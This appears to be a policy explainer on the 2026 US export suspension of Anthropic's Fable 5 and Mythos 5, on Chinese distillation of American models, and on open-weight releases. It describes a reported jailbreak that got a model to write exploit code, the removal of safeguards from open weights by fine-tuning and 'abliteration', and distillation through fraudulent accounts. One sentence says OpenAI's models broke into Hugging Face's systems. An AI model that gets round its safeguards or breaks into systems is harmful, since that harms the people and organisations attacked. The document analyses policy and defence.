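Three days after the launch, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an is-informed letter, which binds a single company. Lutnick required a licence for any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties.

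For this purpose, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The requirement therefore applied to a bank in London, an engineer from India working in California on a temporary visa, and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Export law had given providers little reason to build such a check. When a company asked in 2008 about selling computing over the internet, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

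Officials and Anthropic's engineers then met almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models.

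| From | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | None | Named partners, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| 1 July | General public | A set of US organisations, with more partners to follow |

The partial exemption was possible because Mythos 5 had few customers and Anthropic already knew who they were. Anthropic had no such customer list for Fable 5. A host that has vetted all its customers can exclude particular organisations quite precisely, but one that lets anybody open an account may have to serve either everyone or no one.

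### The Amazon report

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. People on the two sides give very different accounts of how serious that report was.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model. An administration official similarly told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a request to pause had failed. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks, so on this account the letter was meant to give the government time to do that.

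Anthropic answered that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. On 12 June it described the results as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement did not mention. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, and all of them produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

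If that is right, a foreign attacker could have got everything the reported jailbreak provided from a Chinese model. But the test covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it doesn't rule out that somebody could have taken the technique further. Commerce does not appear to have published any technical findings that would help outsiders judge. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks.

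Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, and how easily someone can find them and turn them into an attack. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low for added capability. It would score higher for ease because it apparently took little skill to use. The same report that Anthropic's engineers found trivial could therefore have alarmed officials who looked mainly at how easily the safeguard had failed.

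To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, fast reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick cited such commitments when he withdrew the licence requirement, and that he kept the option of reimposing it if Anthropic failed to meet them.

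### Is a prompt an export?

The letter required a licence for exports and transfers of the models. Whether it could lawfully stop a foreigner from using Fable 5 depends on an argument with four premises:

1. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the government can require this kind of licence only for an export, re-export or transfer of an item that the regulations cover.
2. An export happens when somebody sends such an item out of the country, or releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside it.
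3. A release has to reveal the technology or source code, or pass it on in speech or writing.
4. A model that answers a prompt thereby sends, reveals or passes on its own technology.

The first two premises are fairly secure, and the third follows the definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016). The dispute is about the fourth premise, and four cases help show where that premise holds.

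If Anthropic let a customer in Toronto download the weights, the file would leave the country and the customer would have a working model. That would be an export on almost any reading, unless Anthropic had published the weights for everyone, in which case the EAR would not apply. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers weights the clearest fit for export control because they are the technology itself.

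If a Canadian engineer handles the weights at Anthropic's office in San Francisco, nothing crosses a border, but the engineer has access to the weights themselves. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that this is probably a release, and so a deemed export to Canada. The rule on deemed exports excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can't readily read. Weights, a list of trillions of numbers, are at least as unreadable, but an argument that they qualify for this exclusion would be difficult to win because BIS treated weights as technology in the AI Diffusion Rule. An engineer who only types questions into the model is in a position much closer to a customer's.

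A customer in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a prompt never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered a very similar case in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), when a company asked about programs that customers use online without downloading them. BIS reasoned that the foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, so "there is no export of software". It added that there might be an export of technology in such a case, but didn't explain when. In 2016 it said that potential access to technology is not, by itself, a release.

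The last case is an answer that itself contains controlled technical data. Suppose a user in Moscow asks how to make a component on the control list, and the model supplies unpublished details needed to produce it. The answer has then carried the technology to Moscow. Under the 2009 opinion, selling computing time was not subject to the EAR, but any controlled technical data the provider sent along with it was. So some answers could be exports even if access to the model is not. That would justify controlling those answers, which are a very small part of what hundreds of millions of people ask for.

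### The government's case and its critics

Commerce has not published its full legal reasoning, but Lutnick cited two powers in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that section before. The second is a provision of the EAR that lets BIS require a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with certain countries' military intelligence services.

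The government could defend the letter as a way to prevent dangerous answers. Nobody can tell in advance which prompts will draw out help with a cyberattack, and somebody had just found a way around the filter meant to catch them. If the filter is unreliable, only a ban on access reliably stops the answers. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend the letter on preventive grounds like these. It could also argue that prolonged access has the same effect as a release, because anyone who collects enough answers can rebuild much of the model's ability through distillation. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes the broader point that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they are for.

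Critics reply that the same argument would make giving object code to a foreigner in the United States a deemed export, because people can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it. The law does not treat it as one, and the Harvard Law Review essay asks why the possibility of distillation should count for more. The objection seems right for foreigners inside the country. It helps users abroad less, because the exception for object code applies only to deemed exports, and sending a program overseas is an ordinary export whether or not anyone can read it. Those users have to rely on the simpler point that Anthropic sent them no program.

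The letter's scope is another weakness. The military-intelligence provision concerns China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela and a few other countries, but Lutnick applied the requirement to Canadians and Britons as well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for fearing diversion, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce normally uses such letters for sales to particular buyers, such as buyers of chip-making equipment in China.

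Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. The bill suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked this power, but legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have.

The argument that Fable 5 was exempt because Anthropic had made it widely available is even weaker, since Anthropic had sold the public access to the model but had not published it.

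On the whole, the critics have the stronger argument about ordinary prompts, while Commerce's is stronger about weights and perhaps about particular answers. Commerce can use a letter to add a licence requirement to an export, but it can't make a service an export if the law doesn't treat it as one. Relying on the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced entry for model weights wouldn't have helped Commerce either, because Anthropic's customers never received any weights.

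On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 act sets out for identifying an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Kessler confirmed in July that there had been no interagency review and said that "is-informed" letters don't need one. His answer covers the EAR provision, but it doesn't obviously cover the emerging-technology section, which has its own procedure.

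### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company alleged "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asked the judge to vacate the order. It also sought to regain access while the case was pending.

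Legion argues that Commerce exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. It also argues that the model and its answers are "informational materials", like books and films, which Congress has protected from restriction under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The 2018 act has no such protection, so the first argument matters more.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. Public reporting up to early December 2026 mentions no ruling in the case. The government can argue that there is no order left to vacate, and Legion can answer that Lutnick expressly kept the option of issuing another. Unless a court decides whether Commerce has the power to issue such an order, companies will have to guess. Kessler seems content with that uncertainty. He told the House committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary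 process for new models that President Trump set up by executive order on 2 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that, on the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners.

### Allies who lost access

Lutnick made no exception for allied countries in the first letter. British users lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test its safeguards. Companies and public bodies in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their contracts, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). In an open letter dated two days after the shutdown, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists asked the US government to lift the restriction. They argued that defenders had lost their best tool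 for finding flaws, without any real risk to justify it.

Users lost less than the reaction suggests. Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors stayed available, so a security team in Paris could keep working with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. For less than three weeks, the team lost the advantage of the newest model over the next best. That could matter very little to someone drafting emails, but a good deal to someone defending a network against an attacker with a model of the same class as the newest one.

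Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, are more concerned that access could be withdrawn again. They argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence and that a foreign government can now withdraw it in days. They treat the immediate danger as limited, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, but dependence on the models becomes more serious as they improve.

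Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries can solve this problem by building their own models. They use an estimate that the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. If that growth continued, by the time a country had spent three years matching today's best model, the leaders would be spending 8 to 43 times as much as they do now (2³ to 3.5³). The United States and China also control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend a mixture of cheaper measures: running models on a country's own machines, keeping open-weight models as a fallback, sharing facilities with neighbours, training specialists, and negotiating guarantees of access with the United States.

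Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disputes the popular reading of the episode as an American "kill switch" for Europe. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) accepts that the control may have been disproportionate but argues that it was not a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. American customers also lost the models, which supports his view of the intent. Dependence on foreign models is still a concern, because a hospital that loses a service is equally harmed whether or not the government meant to target its country.

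A stronger reply to the demand for independence is that a provider can offer foreigners a model this capable only because it can withdraw access. When Anthropic had to fix Fable 5, it added a new filter before switching the model back on, and no customer could keep using the old version. If it had given the weights to a dozen allied governments, it would have had to persuade each of them to install the filter, and any of them could have removed it. The United States would also have had to trust all twelve to keep the weights safe, and in June it could not have cut off those governments or anyone who had stolen a copy from them.

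That reply justifies hosting, but not the way Lutnick used it. A provider could keep the weights at home and still promise foreign customers notice, a stated reason and a way to appeal. Negotiated guarantees of access would involve roughly these promises, and their value would depend on the exceptions. Governments usually keep an exception for national security in such agreements, and national security was the reason Lutnick gave in June.

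## Training on another model's answers

After a provider cuts off a foreign customer, the customer still has the model's answers, though not its weights. With enough of those answers, another developer can train its own model to answer in the same way, a process called distillation. Engineers call the first model the teacher and the second the student.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a finished model, while a distiller gets only examples of the model's output and still has to train a model on them. Distillation lets a company skip much of the work of finding out what a good answer to a hard problem looks like, which an independent developer has to do itself. Distillation is harder to distinguish from ordinary training, because the public web contains so much AI-written text that almost any new model learns something from older ones. However, a distiller deliberately chooses the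 teacher model and usually chooses the questions too.

### How a student model learns

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then chooses one. The distiller sends the teacher a large set of prompts, records the answers, and adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities come close to the teacher's. If the teacher's probabilities are visible, training minimises

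loss = − Σₜ Σᵥ T(v | t) × log S(v | t)

Here t runs over the positions in the answer and v over the tokens in the vocabulary. T(v | t) is the probability the teacher gives token v at position t, given the prompt and the answer so far, and S(v | t) is the student's. The loss is smallest when the two probabilities are equal for every token at every position.

Suppose the teacher gives "large" 70 per cent, "big" 25 per cent and "huge" 5 per cent. A student that can see those numbers learns all three from one example. A customer of a hosted model usually sees only the chosen word, so the formula shrinks to

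loss = − Σₜ log S(chosen token | t)

This one example teaches the student only to favour "large". Over many answers, the teacher writes "big" about a quarter of the time, so the student can still approach the teacher's probabilities, but it needs far more text.

Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle. Recent models work through a hard problem at length before they answer, and many providers show customers only a summary of that work. A student model that sees only the final answer to a maths problem learns the result but not how to reach it, so distillers try hard to obtain the full reasoning.

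Imitation is also only one stage of training. The developer must first train the student on a huge body of ordinary text, at its own expense. After imitation, it can use reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. The developer can also use the teacher to write the tasks or grade the attempts. The student can in principle surpass the teacher at this stage, because the reward can depend on, for example, whether a program runs rather than whether it resembles the teacher's.

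### What American developers allege

OpenAI has complained about large-scale collection of its models' output since early 2025. According to Just Security, it told the House committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting that output. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during this collection, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

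In June Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic counted almost 25,000 accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger figures.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
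|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The companies mostly got access through resellers and false accounts. Anthropic linked 5,380 accounts to one ten-day Moonshot operation and more than 1,500 to Xiaomi, the phone maker.

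Not all of these exchanges became training data. Z.ai used Claude largely to clean up text it had already collected, and Alibaba also used it for ordinary engineering. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and showed those customers Claude's answers, without telling them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in those ten days. One came from a user whom Anthropic considers probably linked to the Chinese army, and who was unknowingly asking a restricted American model to analyse surveillance footage of one person.

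Only Anthropic can see its logs, and it competes with the companies it accuses. But the US government has made the same accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies put the total at "billions of tokens" since late 2024. Large models are trained on trillions of tokens, so if distillation really is the core, a small amount of good data at the end of training must greatly improve a model.

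Chinese officials have rejected the accusations. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said they had no basis in fact or law. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that the embassy in Washington called the American talk of distillation a deliberate attack on China's progress. The embassy's response addresses American motives but not the numbers.

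Some Chinese developers have published papers about distilling American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In one paper from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. The dispute is over the scale of distillation, the use of false accounts, and how much of Chinese developers' progress distillation explains.

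### How much ability transfers

Early experiments suggested that a model can copy another's style much more easily than its ability. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters thought the imitations were competitive with ChatGPT. But on targeted tests, the imitations closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the data covered heavily. Starting from a better base model helped more than adding more of ChatGPT's answers.

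DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model gives a more favourable result for imitation. DeepSeek trained two copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The first, trained with reinforcement learning alone, solved 47 per cent of the problems in a difficult American maths competition. The second, trained to imitate about 800,000 examples produced with R1, solved 72.6 per cent. But DeepSeek was copying its own model and had access to R1's full reasoning, which customers of a closed model normally can't see.

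These results are compatible. Distillation seems to work well when the student model is already capable and the examples include the teacher's reasoning, and badly when a weak student is trained only on finished answers. Large Chinese developers have strong base models, so the 2023 result probably understates what they can gain.

Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation significantly improves a student model even with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It also reports that distillation can help a student reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. This is plausible because better general reasoning helps with nearly everything. However, Anthropic gives no figures for the effect, and it has an interest in governments taking distillation seriously.

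### The argument over Kimi K3

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot in July of training Kimi K3 on the best output of Anthropic's Fable. The dates make it unlikely that Fable played a large role. Fable 5 was on general release for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 for download in July. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in training, but Opus is more likely to have been the main source because it had been available for much longer. Consistent with this, Anthropic reported in September that most of the requests it caught Moonshot relaying went to Opus.

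The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but never took full control of a target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the leading American models, tested with their safeguards off, did so in 20. This gap could result from training on Claude's public answers, which would include few examples of exploits because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests.

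That fits the distillation account, but other explanations fit too. Writing a full exploit is one of the hardest tasks in the test, and a model several months behind would probably fail there first, wherever its training data came from. Moonshot may also not have trained for it. And if Anthropic is right that hacking ability can transfer through unrelated exchanges, a shortage of hacking examples explains less than it seems to. Each of these two arguments weakens the other, though they don't quite contradict each other, since a student model could gain some hacking ability and still fail at the hardest part.

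The AI commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks training on Claude's answers clearly contributed to Kimi K3's capabilities but accounts for far from all of them. Kimi K3 was the largest open model yet, and its size alone would explain many of its gains. A preliminary estimate of its overall capability also fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, whereas a sudden jump from distilling Fable should have put it above the trend. This doesn't rule out steady distillation, which could have been raising the whole trend since 2024.

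An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* says nobody knows what proportion of Kimi K3's advanced abilities came from distillation, which still seems right.

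Better evidence may come as the supply of answers shrinks. In October Anthropic said new safeguards had reduced by 90 to 99 per cent the amount of reasoning text that outsiders could extract (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026). A month later Z.ai had still not released GLM-5.5, which it had planned for November, and one person familiar with the matter partly blamed tighter defences against distillation (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). One anonymous source on one late model is weak evidence. But if Chinese developers fall further behind over the next year while their computing power holds steady, the case for a large effect will be much stronger.

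### Why hosting is partly a copying problem

Answers can be copied as freely as model weights, so once a student model's developer has a set of them, it can reuse them for every later model at no further charge and pass them on to others. Some resellers of access to Claude record their customers' conversations and sell them to AI companies. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company SenseTime bought such transcripts, which gave it training data without having to question Claude itself.

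A model's answers are worth much less than its weights, though. The weights contain everything the model learned, including what no customer ever asked about, and can be used immediately. Half of a weights file is close to useless, but half of a set of answers is still useful for training a student model. A host can therefore reduce its loss by catching a distiller early, which is not possible once weights have leaked.

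The answers are also cheap. If an average answer runs to 2,000 tokens and the provider charges $25 per million tokens, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would cost about $1.2 million and Alibaba's 151 million about $7.6 million. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $225 million. But the distiller also has to pay for its own base model and for the chips to run the resulting model. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports the agencies' complaint that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the distilled data. That figure also leaves out the earlier experiments.

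Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a distiller needs advanced chips to use the answers at scale. Training on the answers does require these chips, but collecting them does not, because the provider's chips generate the answers. A Chinese company that sends Claude a million requests a day is in effect using American computing power that it could not lawfully import.

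The student model also lacks the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic's filters run on Anthropic's computers, and the student's developer decides whether to build its own. If the developer publishes the weights, hobbyists and criminals can use whatever capabilities the student learned from the teacher.

### Government responses

Export law barely applies to training on another model's answers. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in *Fortune* that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. The AI Diffusion Rule would have covered some cases, but BIS never enforced it.

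The White House and Congress have mostly threatened to act. In April Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing mainly China-based groups of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter abroad. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Public reporting up to early December mentions no company that the government has listed or sanctioned for distillation.

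Adding a company to the Entity List might not do much. SenseTime has been on the list since 2019 and Z.ai since January 2025, for other reasons, and Anthropic accuses both of training on its models' answers. A company that already uses false accounts isn't going to apply for a licence. Listing could still hurt a company like Moonshot by frightening off American customers and suppliers.

The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models, and consider them for the Entity List and sanctions under a 1977 emergency-powers law, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A section of the Senate's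 defence bill would stop the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese developers, or models substantially derived from theirs, including by distillation. That section is still a proposal, and it would not stop Chinese companies from collecting American models' answers.

Any law on distillation has to avoid banning a standard technique. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Anthropic itself calls the method legitimate. Distillation isn't illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their output to train competing models. American officials raised the subject with their Chinese counterparts in Chengdu in July. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese officials defended distillation as normal practice but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. The Chinese officials made no concrete commitments.

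The strongest complaint is therefore about the use of stolen payment cards and false identities, and about customers' private conversations being passed to a foreign company without their knowledge. Governments can punish those acts without deciding whether a model's answers belong to its developer. A company that bought the answers openly and broke only the terms of service could train an equally good model, but the case against it would be much harder to make.

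## Openly released weights and how far they trail the best closed models

Many developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download a working model and keep it, without stealing files, opening a false account or training a model on another model's answers. In recent tests, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by two to eight months. Much of that range comes from differences in how testers measure the gap.

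### What open release means

In an open release, a developer chooses to let anyone download a model's weights. Journalists often call such models "open source", which stretches the term. Open-source software comes with its source code, so other programmers can see how it works and rebuild it. People can run and adjust a model's weights, but they can't recreate them without the training data and code, which developers usually keep private.

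Epoch AI sorts open-weight models by whether the licence allows any use, restricts some uses or forbids commercial ones. Z.ai's GLM-5 is in the most permissive group, Google's Gemma 4 31B comes with restrictions, and Meta allowed only non-commercial use of OPT-175B in 2022. These terms matter to companies, but they don't technically prevent a fraudster from running a downloaded model.

Leaked weights can end up on the same drives as openly released ones, but without the developer's consent. Reputable companies are then wary of building on the model, and the developer doesn't supply the code and instructions that make it run well. Someone who uses a hosted model for free has no copy of the weights. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion weights, through a marketplace for hosted models under the pseudonym Ox Alpha, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model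 became popular there, but Z.ai could have withdrawn it at any time before publishing the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

### What the developer gives up for good

A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, close accounts, repair safeguards and withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. A developer that has published its model's weights keeps these powers over its own hosted version but not over other people's copies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this loss of control as permanent.

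Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that safety tests also lose much of their value when a model's weights are openly released. Suppose a laboratory tests model A before release and finds that it refuses dangerous requests. A user downloads A, trains it a little further so that it stops refusing, and uploads the result as A₁. Someone else gives A₁ the tools to act on its own and uploads that as A₂. The laboratory tested only A, and nobody has to test A₁ or A₂ before using them.

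Removing the safeguards is cheap. In one experiment that Toh and Jain cite, researchers undid the safety training of the 70-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Anthropic weakened the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 by "abliteration", which edits the weights to suppress the internal pattern behind refusals. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the altered model refused less and could still do most of its normal tasks.

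The developer also loses less if the safeguards were weak to begin with. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an earlier Z.ai model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved writing an exploit without an openly malicious purpose, so an attacker who words requests that way doesn't need to remove the safeguards.

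Developers still control when they release a model's weights. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the time to strengthen safeguards and let vetted security partners evaluate the model. The partners' early access probably did some good, but the stronger safeguards are less useful because anyone with the weights can remove them.

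### What users gain

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so no patient records leave the building. Its engineers can train the model further on medical text, and nobody can suddenly replace it with a version that behaves differently. Other benefits listed by Toh and Jain include adaptation to neglected languages, independent auditing and reproducible research. AISI needs access to weights for some of its safety research.

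In June 2026, customers gained a practical reason to want models that don't depend on a provider. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer on 12 June, and four days later Z.ai released GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was weaker, but the Commerce Department could not switch off a downloaded copy by sending a letter. That permanence worries AISI, but customers want it after losing a service.

Open-weight models also tend to cost less, which helps both attackers and defenders. They are cheaper partly because any company with enough chips can host one and compete on price. AISI calculated that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' list prices.

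Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The July incident supports Delangue's argument, but Hugging Face employs far more people who can deploy a new model than most hospitals do.

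### Why American controls barely touch this route

Someone in Ohio who downloads Kimi K3, a Chinese model, is bringing a file into the United States, so they don't need an export licence. If someone in Brazil downloads it from Hugging Face, an American company, the file may well leave an American server, but they don't need a licence either, because published technology generally falls outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

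Many of these models would have fallen below the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 training operations anyway. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a tenth of the threshold, to train V4 Pro, which it released in April 2026.

BIS could try to stop an American developer from publishing its weights, but this would achieve little because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on 3 December. The best American one was Ergo, which Amazon had released two days earlier. It trailed the best closed models by about three months more than Kimi did. If BIS had blocked Ergo, anyone who wanted an open-weight model could have downloaded a better one from Moonshot.

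The White House's voluntary framework for new models provides for reviews of certain closed models for hacking risk but so far doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web. Chip controls affect open release only indirectly, by making it harder for Moonshot or Z.ai to train the next model and for some users to run it.

Decisions in China therefore matter more to this route than decisions in Washington. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have all published the weights of their leading models, and Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro as recently as 4 November 2026. Alibaba has been more selective. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. It is unclear how far Beijing steers these choices, and Z.ai presented its two-week delay as its own decision. China already requires licences to export drone parts. A similar requirement for weights could reduce the supply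 of open-weight models far more than any American rule, though it would not affect the copies people already have.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available as a hosted model on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. British and American testers from UK AISI and CAISI examined the hosted version between those dates. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks.

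Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights and a technical report before the end of the month. The Decoder noted that the model had scored close to Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks.

### How to define the lag

The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in a form that excluded users can obtain. To measure it, a tester needs a score for capability. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model with score s on day d, and let F(t) be the best score of any closed model available by day t. Then

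lag at release = d − (first day t on which F(t) ≥ s)

Raschka applies this definition to the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, scored 337 on the index. The first publicly available closed model to score that high was Claude Fable 5.1, which became available on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days.

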